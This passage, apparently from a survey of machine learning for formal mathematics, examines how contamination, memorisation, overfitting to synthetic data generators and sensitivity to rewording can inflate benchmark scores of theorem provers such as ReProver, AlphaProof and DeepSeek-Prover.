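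The team trained its prover, ReProver, separately for each split. ReProver searches Mathlib for premises that may be useful and passes them to a language model, which then suggests tactics. The table shows the share of test theorems that each system proved in a single attempt of up to ten minutes.

| System | Random split | Split with new premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic that does no learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
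| GPT-4, without extra training | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without the search for premises | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's score fell by about half. Yang and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had overestimated their provers by using random splits, which allowed the provers to prove difficult-looking theorems by memorising the proofs of similar ones.

But `tidy`, which cannot memorise anything, also fell, from 23.8% to 5.3%. GPT-4's score fell by a similar amount, although it was the same model in both tests. The theorems in the second test must be harder, and it is unclear how much of ReProver's fall remains after allowing for that. ReProver lost 24.9 percentage points and `tidy` lost 18.5, which leaves about 6 points that memorisation might explain. In proportional terms, however, the trained prover fell less than the untrained one: ReProver's second score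 was about half its first, while `tidy`'s was less than a quarter.

The problem from the invented example also occurs here with real data. A cleaner experiment would test two copies of ReProver on the same theorems, one trained with close relatives of those theorems and one trained without them.

Which split gives the fairer score also depends on which theorems the tool will be used to prove. Someone adding a block of similar lemmas to Mathlib wants a tool that can write the fourth proof after seeing the first three, and the random split is a reasonable test of that. For someone starting a new area of mathematics, the split with new premises is closer to the real task.

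### Contaminated benchmarks and fresh arithmetic

There is more direct evidence that models have memorised mathematical test problems written in ordinary language. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of benchmark problems and had language models continue the text. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Many different questions could begin this way, but given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the benchmark, asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

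When given the first 60% of each problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. The AIME competition is an especially good comparison because its style changes little from year to year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025, which appeared after its release.

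This matters for theorem proving because miniF2F also draws on MATH and AIME. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the Qwen3 models, the starting point for Pythagoras-Prover. A prover that has memorised a solution in words still has to turn it into a Lean proof that the kernel accepts, so it probably gains less from memorisation than a model that only has to give the final answer.

Completing a problem from memory is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't measure inflation, because the model may remember many easy problems that it could have solved anyway. To study the effect on scores, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. No model could have seen these expressions before, and the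 Qwen models' accuracy declined on long calculations.

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics. Wu and colleagues then investigated this result using the two kinds of problem. They reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama gained little or got worse. But on new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

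Their explanation is that the training algorithm tends to strengthen answers the model already considers very likely, even when the rewards are random. On MATH-500 these include memorised answers, so the score goes up. Part of the increase came from learning the expected format. The original model scored much higher on MATH-500 when the evaluators left out the standard chat formatting, and training raised its score with that formatting to about the same level.

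The study gives convincing evidence that the model had memorised benchmark problems. It gives weaker evidence of how much memorisation raised the scores, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Many of their answers are long decimals, and the team had to give partial credit for near misses to make training work. A model that has memorised problems can also have real ability, and Wu and colleagues note that Qwen performs well on recent problems that it could not complete from memory.

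### Three hard cases

A student who works through twenty years of past papers before an exam will probably score higher than an equally able student who doesn't. Most people would call this legitimate preparation. If the score is used to predict results on future papers of the same exam, it is fair, because the student would do about as well next year. If an employer reads it as a measure of general mathematical ability, it may be inflated. And if this year's paper repeats an old question, the score is slightly inflated even as a prediction of next year's result. A prover trained on contest problems is in a similar position, although its training set may contain two million of them.

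A generator may cover the whole target population. For example, there are exactly a million equations of the form ax + b = c in which a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 100, so a developer could train a system on every one. A system that stored all million answers would score 100% on both the target population and any benchmark of such equations. Its inflation would be zero, even though it only looked up answers, like Block's machine.

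A generator may produce every type of problem in the target population but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a prover solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. If 95% of the benchmark is easy, as in the generator's output, the prover scores 87%. If 95% of the target population is hard, its expected score there is 33%. The benchmark score is then inflated by 54 points, even though the training data includes every type of problem.

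The most difficult case is AlphaProof, which trains on variants of the test problem during the test. When a long search fails, a language model writes many related statements, such as simpler or more general versions of the problem. AlphaProof tries to prove them and learns from the results, using the same reinforcement learning as in its main training. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system trains only on the target problem and its variants at this stage, not on the 80 million general problems. Hubert and colleagues report the following scores (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

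| Budget per problem | miniF2F (corrected) | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam problems come from even-numbered years since 1990, which the team had kept out of the main training. At test time, however, AlphaProof trains on each test problem and close variants of it, which almost any contamination filter would flag. But the system creates these variants from the problem statement, without seeing a solution, and can do the same for any new problem. It did so at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three problems that were new at the time, after two to three days of training on each.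 The score is therefore contaminated in the literal sense, but it is fair evidence for the claim that AlphaProof can solve about 56% of Putnam problems with 500 TPU-days for each.

The score is inflated as evidence for other claims. Someone asking how well the trained network does on a new problem in two minutes should expect 27.9%. We also can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the variants rather than the extra compute, because 500 TPU-days is a thousand times the largest search budget listed. AlphaProof can also train for several test problems at once. If it did so on a benchmark, variants of one problem might help it solve another, and a mathematician with a single problem would not get that benefit.

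### The argument that synthetic data inflates scores

The usual argument against scores from synthetically trained provers has three steps:

1. Provers train on synthetic theorems that resemble the benchmark problems.
2. This training raises their benchmark scores.
3. It raises their scores on the target population by less.

If all three are true, the synthetic data must increase inflation, because inflation is the benchmark score minus the score on the target population. For example, if the data add 10 points to the first score and 4 to the second, inflation grows by 6 points.

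The claim that training data resembles the test problems does not hold for AlphaGeometry's random figures, but it is much harder to deny for Lean provers trained on problems from the same contests as miniF2F. Their developers can answer that filters remove copies and leave only problems of the same general type, like the past papers a student practices on. This is reasonable if the filters work, but they are worst at catching reworded problems and shared proof templates.

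Some direct evidence suggests that such training raises benchmark scores. Leang and colleagues tested Pythagoras-Prover before and after training on the larger collection, which included rewritten versions of its formal problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the larger model's miniF2F score rose from 84.0% to 89.8%, or 14 more problems, and the smaller model's rose from 79.1% to 86.1%. But any further training might have helped, and the collection also contained proofs from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on problems that resemble miniF2F from the benefit of more practice with Lean.

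Whether the score is inflated then depends on whether the target population gains less than the benchmark, and the best available evidence partly favours the developers. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without their 33.7-billion-token collection, much of which consists of lemmas, proof attempts and corrections written by other models, then fine-tuned both versions in the same way. The collection raised the score on miniF2F from 73.4% to 85.3%, and on the undergraduate exercises in ProofNet from 28.4% to 40.4%. The largest gain was on the abstract algebra exercises in FATE-M, from 68.0% to 85.3%. If the collection had helped mainly by resembling contest problems, the largest gain should have been on miniF2F.

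The result is only suggestive, because the model had less room to improve on miniF2F than on the other two, and the model also learned from the collection to use Lean's feedback, which is useful for any theorem. Still, readers interested in undergraduate exercises seem to have little reason to discount the improvement. The result provides almost no evidence about software verification or research mathematics. Synthetic data could even reduce inflation if it helped more with unfamiliar problems than with a benchmark the prover had already nearly mastered.

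## Overfitting to the generator

Suppose a program generates true-or-false puzzles, and the true ones always happen to be longer than the false ones. A model trained on these puzzles could learn to judge them by length alone. It would answer every new puzzle from the same program correctly but do no better than chance on puzzles written by people.

A model has overfitted to the generator when it succeeds on new samples from the generator that produced its training data but fails on the same kind of task from another source. Unlike contamination, this can happen when every test problem is new, so a filter that searches for copies will not detect it. Testing on held-out generated problems doesn't reveal it either, because they share the same patterns as the training problems.

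### INT, a generator with adjustable settings

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *INT*, made what they believed was the first attempt to test whether provers generalise to different distributions of problems. INT generates theorems about algebraic equalities and inequalities, and its settings let researchers change one property of the theorems at a time. It works like this:

1. Choose an axiom order, which is the sequence of axioms that the proof will use.
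2. Start with a trivial statement, such as a = a.
3. Use the next axiom to change the statement, adding an assumption if the axiom needs one.
4. When the sequence ends, output the final statement and its assumptions as a theorem.

The recorded steps also provide a proof. The paper's worked example uses four axioms.

| Axiom | Resulting statement |
|---|---|
| (start) | a = a |
| Addition is associative | a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c |
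| Addition is commutative | a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c |
| If x = y, then x ≥ y | a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c |
| Inequalities can be added | (a + (b + c)) + d ≥ ((b + a) + c) + e, assuming d ≥ e |

The theorem is that a + (b + c) + d ≥ b + a + c + e whenever d ≥ e. Lean's `linarith` could prove it in one line. INT's own small proof assistant offers only the axioms, so a prover has to choose each axiom and the expressions to apply it to.

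The team trained neural networks to imitate the generated proofs and tested six kinds of generalisation:

1. New theorems made with the same settings.
2. More complicated starting expressions, such as a + (b + c) in place of a + b.
3. New axiom orders.
4. New combinations of axioms.
5. A different number of distinct axioms in the proof.
6. Shorter or longer proofs.

Success rates on new theorems made with the same settings were within 2 percentage points of those on the training problems. A developer who ran only this test would have found no sign of overfitting. The results for new axiom orders were very different. The table compares a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a graph network, which processes each formula as a diagram of its operations.

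| Axiom orders in training | Transformer, trained orders | Transformer, new orders | Graph network, trained orders | Graph network, new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 87.6% | 21.1% |
| 500 | 93.4% | 62.8% | 86.6% | 53.6% |
| 2,000 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| 5,000 | 93.7% | 91.8% | 75.7% | 74.7% |

Each network trained on 1.5 million problems, however many orders they covered, so the transformer's improvement from 10.0% to 91.8% came from more variety rather than more data. The improvement also shows that the theorems with new orders weren't too hard for this type of network. It's unlikely that 5,000 orders covered nearly all the possible ones. INT has 18 axioms, which gives almost 1.5 million conceivable orders for a seven-step proof with three distinct axioms, although the generator may not be able to use them all.

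New combinations of axioms gave a similar result. The transformer proved 29.3% of the test theorems after training on 25 combinations and 91.3% after training on 300. Changing the number of distinct axioms by one mattered much less, lowering either network's success rate by between 5% and 6% on average.

Adding one operation to the starting expression reduced the transformer's success rate by 25.6% on average, and adding two reduced it by 31.5%. The graph network never lost more than 3%. Overfitting therefore depends on the design of the network as well as on the data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the graph network benefited from an interface that only lets it propose valid steps. Even so, the transformer proved more theorems in most of the tests.

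For longer proofs, the team also tested whether the graph network did better with a tree search that tried different axioms at each step. The table shows the network's success rates without search, followed by its rates with search in brackets.

| Length of training proofs | Three-step theorems | Five-step theorems | Seven-step theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 92% (98%) | 50% (64%) | 25% (40%) |
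| 5 steps | 91% (97%) | 80% (92%) | 64% (78%) |
| 7 steps | 81% (96%) | 70% (92%) | 58% (81%) |

Long proofs are harder regardless of training, so the networks are best compared within the last column, where all three face the same test. Without search, the network trained on three-step proofs proved 25% of the seven-step theorems, while the one trained on seven-step proofs proved 58%. Search improved every result, but the network trained on three-step proofs still proved only half as many seven-step theorems as the one trained on seven-step proofs.

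Wu, Jiang and colleagues warn against using INT alone, because a hand-written program might do well on it and still fail on real mathematics. They recommend combining it with collections of human-written theorems. Their experiments show how a prover can overfit to a generator, but even a prover that passes all six tests has only learned to handle INT's theorems.

### Two generators for the same task

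In INT, the test theorems often have a property that the training theorems lacked. A stricter experiment uses two generators that can each produce every problem of a given type, but with different probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this with simple logic puzzles in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("if smart, evil"), then asks whether another statement follows. Applying the rules repeatedly until they yield no new facts always gives the right answer.

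The team trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on examples of these puzzles to test whether it would learn a correct method for solving them. They had first proved that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its internal parameters by hand to carry out such a method. This version solved every puzzle.

One generator, here called "rules first", picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The other, "answers first", sets which statements are true and then generates facts and rules consistent with those answers. The table shows BERT's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs. Random guessing would give 50%.

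| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, because a model that had learned the correct method, which is the same for both generators, would do well on both. That conclusion may be too strong for the model trained on rules-first puzzles, which still scored 96% on three-step puzzles from the other generator. It had learned something that worked for short chains of reasoning, though clearly not the general method.

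The same problem occurs in calculus, on a task that is closer to theorem proving because the model has to write out a solution that a program can check. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to find integrals, which a program can check by differentiating them. They generated training problems in three ways:

- Forward: write a random function, ask the algebra program SymPy to integrate it, and discard the function if SymPy fails.
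- Backward: write a random function and differentiate it. The derivative is the problem and the original function is the solution.
- By parts: combine random functions with integrals already in the collection, using the rule for integration by parts.

The table shows how often at least one of a model's 50 best candidates was correct.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
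|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Overfitting explains only part of the 17.2% score. Many of the backward test problems are difficult, and SymPy could solve only 30% of them. They are also long, averaging 70 symbols, while the longest forward training problem had 69. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the low score in the other direction. The model trained on backward problems scored 99.7% on backward test problems but failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x), which a calculus student could integrate by hand.

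### The cues that models learn

The number of rules was one cue in the logic puzzles. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are many rules. In the rules-first puzzles, about half the answers were "true" when there were 38 rules, compared with 92.7% when there were 80. A model can therefore score well above chance by counting rules, without applying any of them.

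To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang, Li and colleagues discarded puzzles until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On the hardest puzzles, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A new model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on six-step puzzles from the answers-first generator, compared with 57.3% for the original. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure but leaves a large part unexplained.

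Other cues include the number of facts and the average number of conditions in a rule. Removing several cues at once requires generating many more puzzles because together they predict the answer more strongly. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true", so balancing this group would require generating at least 5.5 times as many puzzles. Among those that also had a particular average number of conditions and exactly 58 rules, the share was 99.1%, and balancing would require at least 55.6 times as many.

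These cues follow from the logic of the puzzles, so a more careful programmer couldn't easily have avoided them. But their strength varies between generators, so a model that relies on them will make more mistakes when the generator changes.

Length is an obvious cue in integration. Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their solutions 21, while forward problems averaged 19 and their solutions 50. Lample and Charton explain that a model trained on backward problems learns that integrating tends to shorten an expression, which is usually wrong for forward problems.

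Cues can also go unnoticed in collections that nobody designed as training data. Some algebra programs have to process variables in a particular order, and a bad choice can make a calculation much slower. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes attempts to train models to choose the order. Other software automatically generated most of the problems in the usual collection. For its three-variable problems, one of the six possible orders is best far more often than the others. A model could have looked skilful by favouring that order, and researchers overlooked the imbalance until 2023.

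A Lean prover has to write a proof, so it can't succeed by guessing that a theorem is true. It can still use cues to decide which step to try next. For example, after training on only 100 axiom orders, INT's transformer may have learned which axiom usually follows which. This would work well on new theorems with the same orders and badly on theorems with different ones.

### Why generators tend to make easy problems

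A generator usually has to supply the answer to each problem it produces, quickly enough to make millions of examples. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that this requirement restricts which problems it can make.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no problems that are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. For example, a solution to a set of logical constraints is a certificate that the set can be solved, but it is much less obvious how to show briefly that a set has no solution. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that in some cases no short certificate exists. Nobody has proved this assumption, and a proof would also settle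 whether P equals NP.

Informally, the theorem is that if NP differs from coNP, any fast program that generates instances of an NP-hard problem with correct answers must leave some instances out. The instances it can generate also form an easier problem that is not NP-hard.

The proof relies on the program's random choices, which we can think of as coin flips. Anyone with a record of the flips can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same instance with the same answer, so the record is a short certificate for that answer. The program can therefore produce only instances whose answers have short certificates, and under the assumption, some instances of an NP-hard problem have none.

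Problems that are "easier" in this sense can still be hard in practice. But Yehuda and colleagues construct an extreme case, an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost every long generated example reveals the answer, whichever fast generator produced it. They suspect, but don't prove, that many ordinary problems have a milder version of this defect.

They also tried a realistic example, deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A conventional prover labelled a small set of examples, and a program turned each into 99 more by making changes that preserved the answer. After training, a neural network scored 94.2% on 500,000 new examples made the same way. It did worse on a complete set of 537 million pairs of short queries, even though answering "no" every time would have been right for more than 90% of them. It did worse still on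 a balanced set of larger queries, though these may also have been harder.

The theorem applies less directly to Lean provers, which learn from proofs and don't need examples of unprovable statements. Yehuda and colleagues also exclude methods such as reinforcement learning that don't need labelled examples. In principle, a fast program could write random text, keep whatever Lean accepts, and eventually produce any theorem with a short proof, but nearly all of its output would be trivial. The practical concern for Lean provers is that a generator will produce difficult theorems too rarely, even if it can produce them.

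Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, looked for a way to generate harder problems. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a set of constraints could all hold at once. A random set almost always has a solution when there are few constraints per variable and almost never has one when there are many, so in both cases a model can guess the answer by counting constraints and variables. In a narrow range between the two, about half of the sets have a solution, and counting helps little. They took most of their problems from this range and translated them into English rules, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples".

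RuleTaker, an earlier collection of generated puzzles, uses a language that can express very difficult problems, but a standard solver could settle at least half of its puzzles without guessing. Two language models trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5% and 98.7% on new RuleTaker puzzles, but 57.7% and 59.6% on hard puzzles in the same style, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.

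Training on hard problems helped. A model trained on ten-variable problems from the narrow range scored 86.4% on hard test problems, compared with 78.7% for a model trained on problems from the whole range. It also did slightly better on easy ones (92.4% against 89.7%). But this training didn't teach the model a method that worked for problems of every size. The best model, trained on hard problems with 5 to 12 variables, scored 88.5% on hard problems with 12 variables, 72.7% with 30 and 51.8% with 50.

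### Generated benchmarks for Lean provers

Generators can also make benchmarks for existing provers. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated two kinds of Lean theorem that were unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

The first kind concerns Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The prover gets a machine with one to four internal states and has to prove either that it eventually halts or that it runs forever. There are more than 16 million machines with three states. Mathematicians know the largest number of steps that machines this small can take before halting, so the generator runs each machine for one step more than that. Any machine still running will never halt.

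The second kind mixes ordinary arithmetic with operations on the individual bits of a number. For example, x + y always equals (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), because XOR adds each pair of bits without carrying and AND marks the positions that need a carry. The generator builds similar but much longer identities. A routine procedure can prove every identity of the main type by rewriting both sides in a standard form and comparing four numbers.

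The table shows some of the results, with up to 16 attempts per theorem.

| Model | Turing machines (200) | Bit identities, with a library of lemmas (100) | Bit identities, without the library (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters | 57.5% | 12% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B, a general model | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini, a general model | 27.0% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
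| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Goedel-Prover-SFT solved more than half of miniF2F but none of these theorems. In one failed attempt, it ignored the Turing machine and started to prove a formula for a sequence with a(1) = 1 and a(n + 1) = 2a(n) + 1, which looks like a school competition exercise and suggests that it had practised on such problems. Two other small provers trained for Lean also proved none of the Turing machine theorems, while QwQ-32B, which was not specialised for Lean, proved nearly half. Specialised training may have made the small provers less flexible, although QwQ-32B is also several times larger.

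These results are still weak evidence of overfitting to a generator. Turing machines and bit operations are different subjects from competition algebra, so a prover could fail because it had never learned them. The number of attempts is also misleading for the open models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran them with random variation switched off, so their 16 attempts at a theorem were probably almost identical. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do much better.

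Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. The rules excluded tactics that call an outside solver, but the published examples of solved bit identities use such a tactic, `bv_decide`, to finish the proof. On the Turing machines, the best prover's success rate fell only from 68% with one state to 50% with four, probably in part because most random four-state machines either stop quickly or fall into a simple loop. With each extra state, the difficulty of a typical machine grows much more slowly than the number of possible machines.

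A further experiment helps explain the failures on bit identities. The team split ten proofs into 356 single steps and asked models to choose the right lemma for each. o4-mini got 352 right (98.9%), but it proved only 2% of the full theorems when given the same lemmas. If its mistakes were independent, its single-step accuracy would let it complete a proof of average length, about 36 steps, roughly two-thirds of the time. The single-step test gave the model each intermediate goal, so the harder part was probably planning a long proof. A generator that produces mostly short proofs gives a prover little practice at planning long ones.

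### What more varied training data can fix

Training on problems from a second generator as well usually fixes the model's failure on them. The accuracy of Lample and Charton's model on forward problems rose from 27.5% to 94.3% once its training data included all three kinds of problem. BERT solved both kinds of logic puzzle almost perfectly after training on a mixture.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then made a small change to the answers-first generator so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. On these puzzles, the model trained on both kinds fell to 80.3% accuracy for three-step puzzles and 55.2% for six-step ones, even though the original generators could have produced every new puzzle. The model had learned to handle the two generators it was trained on, but had not learned a method that worked for a third.

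*Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) raises the same doubt about integration. The paper argues that it is unclear whether training on all three kinds of problem removes the overfitting or simply teaches the model all three sets of patterns. It adds that many of the generated test problems closely resemble training problems, which may also have raised the scores.

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the model trained on all three kinds and found that it had not learned some basic rules. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum, although the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Its first answer was wrong for 84.9% of sums of two powers that it could integrate individually, and for 15.0% of sums of two ordinary test problems that it had solved. The model also did worse on problems longer than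 its training problems, which came from expressions with up to 15 operations. Its first answer was wrong on 1.6% of new problems of that size and on 59.2% of those with 35 operations.

Checking more answers hid some of these failures. On simple exponential functions, the model's first answer was wrong about 30% of the time, but only about 3% of the problems remained unsolved after the team checked 500 candidates. In many of these cases, the model had assigned a high probability to a wrong answer and ranked the correct one near the bottom. On sums of powers, 70.8% of the pairs remained unsolved even after the team checked 50 candidates. A high pass@k can hide the same poor ranking of answers in a Lean prover.

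The results suggest that variety in the training data helps most when it is in the same property that changes in the test. INT's transformer handled new axiom orders after training on thousands of others, and its training data included every axiom in the new orders. There is much less evidence that variety in one property helps with another, so a prover trained on many axiom orders may still fail on longer proofs.

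These experiments used small networks, most of which learned only from generated examples. Current provers start from language models with much broader training, so the patterns of any one generator should affect them less. But the INT results suggest caution about judging a training set by its size. Two million Lean theorems rewritten from the same competition problems could contain much less variety than their number suggests, particularly if one model did most of the rewriting.

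## Whether success survives a change in the statement

Researchers can also look for fragile skill without building a second generator. They take a problem the prover can already solve, make a small controlled change to the statement, called a perturbation, and check whether the prover still succeeds. The mildest perturbations change only a theorem's wording, so a prover that relies on the mathematics should do equally well on both versions.

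### Equivalent statements

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a definition in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* Let s(T) be the probability that a single attempt proves statement T. A prover has success invariance if

s(T) = s(T′)

for every pair of equivalent statements T and T′. Two statements are equivalent here if one sequence of tactics turns T into T′ and another turns T′ back into T.

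The definition has to limit which tactics count as rewriting a statement. Any two proved theorems imply each other, because each is true whatever else we assume. If every valid argument counted as a rewriting, a prover would need the same success rate on 1 + 1 = 2 as on Fermat's Last Theorem to be success-invariant. It is reasonable to demand success invariance only when the two statements are easy to convert into each other.

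One of the team's pairs comes from a school exercise about a finite set S of natural numbers.

| Version | Assumption | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x is in S exactly when x > 0 and x² + 4x + 4 < 20 | the size of S is 2 |
| Rewritten | x is in S exactly when x > 0 and (x + 2)² < 20 | 2 is the size of S |

In both versions S contains only 1 and 2, since (3 + 2)² is already 25. The rewritten version may be slightly easier, because it gives the factorisation.

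Olejniczak and colleagues built a benchmark of such pairs, miniF2F-rw, in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each of the 488 miniF2F problems.
2. For a fifth of these versions, it wrote a further copy with the variables and assumptions renamed.
3. The team removed versions that made a problem needlessly complicated or gave part of the solution away.
4. Lean checked a proof that each remaining version implies the original, and another that the original implies it.

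This left 5,726 statements. The team split each conversion proof into small steps and first tried a fixed list of standard tactics on each step. If those failed, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got up to eight attempts at the step, which was usually enough. A prover could therefore convert a rewritten statement back to the original first, usually with little work, so a large drop in its score is unlikely to be because the rewritten statements are harder.

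The table compares scores on the original statements with scores on one randomly chosen rewriting of each problem, with eight attempts per problem.

| Prover | Reasons in words first? | Development half, original | Development half, rewritten | Test half, original | Test half, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | No | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | No | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
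| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Yes | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Yes | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | Yes | 73.4% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.5% |

Every prover did worse on the rewritten statements, although chance may explain part of some of the smaller drops. With one attempt per problem, the drops on the test half were larger for the provers that reason first. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B fell from 58.9% to 56.0%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 58.0% to 53.4%. With 32 attempts, they lost only 0.8 and 2.0 points.

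Allowing many attempts per problem hides this kind of weakness. If rewriting a statement cuts a prover's success rate from 50% to 10% per attempt, the prover still has about a 97% chance of finding a proof in 32 attempts. Averaging across problems hides it too. If one problem becomes much easier after rewriting and another much harder, the average may not change, although the prover violates success invariance on both.

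### Trying several wordings

If a prover is sensitive to wording, dividing its attempts among several versions of the same theorem can raise the chance of a proof. Suppose it succeeds on 20% of its attempts at one of two versions and never succeeds on the other, and we don't know which is which. If we pick one version at random and make eight attempts, the chance of a proof is half of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 42%. If we make four attempts at each version, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

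Olejniczak and colleagues prove that spreading a fixed number of attempts over more versions of a statement never lowers the expected success rate, provided that nobody can predict which versions suit the prover. In practice, the prover tends to do better on the original wording, so splitting the attempts can lower the rate. On the test half of miniF2F-rw, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning, solved 66.8% of the problems with 64 attempts at the original and 68.8% with the same number spread over eight rewritings. Goedel-Prover-SFT did not improve when its attempts were spread this way.

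The team also developed a method for making new versions of any theorem during a test. It rewrites parts of the statement using Mathlib results that state an equality or equivalence, then keeps the seven versions whose text is most predictable to the prover. The prover divides its attempts among these and the original. In some cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded on all 16 at a new version.

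### Small compositions of solved inequalities

Other perturbations change the theorem itself but keep it easy for a person who has solved the original. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes two variants of each of 75 inequalities at or below introductory olympiad level. One combines two copies of the inequality, and the other replaces the variables with simple expressions such as their squares.

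A simple case is the inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x. Multiplying it by the same inequality for positive y gives (x + 1/x)(y + 1/y) ≥ 4. Replacing x with x² gives x² + 1/x² ≥ 2, which holds because x² is also positive.

The table gives results for the 25 problems based on the AM–GM inequality, the theorem that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. Each prover had 32 attempts per problem.

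| Prover | Original | Two copies combined | Variables replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) | 59.1% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |

These drops are far larger than those on miniF2F-rw. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did best on the combined problems, possibly because its training included splitting theorems into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-SFT proved only one of the 25 combined inequalities, even with 3,200 attempts per problem.

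The proofs suggest that the combined problems were much harder for most of the provers because they relied on `nlinarith` with a list of squares that can't be negative, the method GPT-f used in 2021 to prove ab ≤ 1. Combining two copies of a problem doubles the number of variables and often raises the degree, so the tactic has many more products to consider. A person would avoid this growth by splitting the problem in two and reusing the first proof, which would make the combined problem little harder than the original. Some provers described the right plan in their comments but abandoned it in the Lean code.

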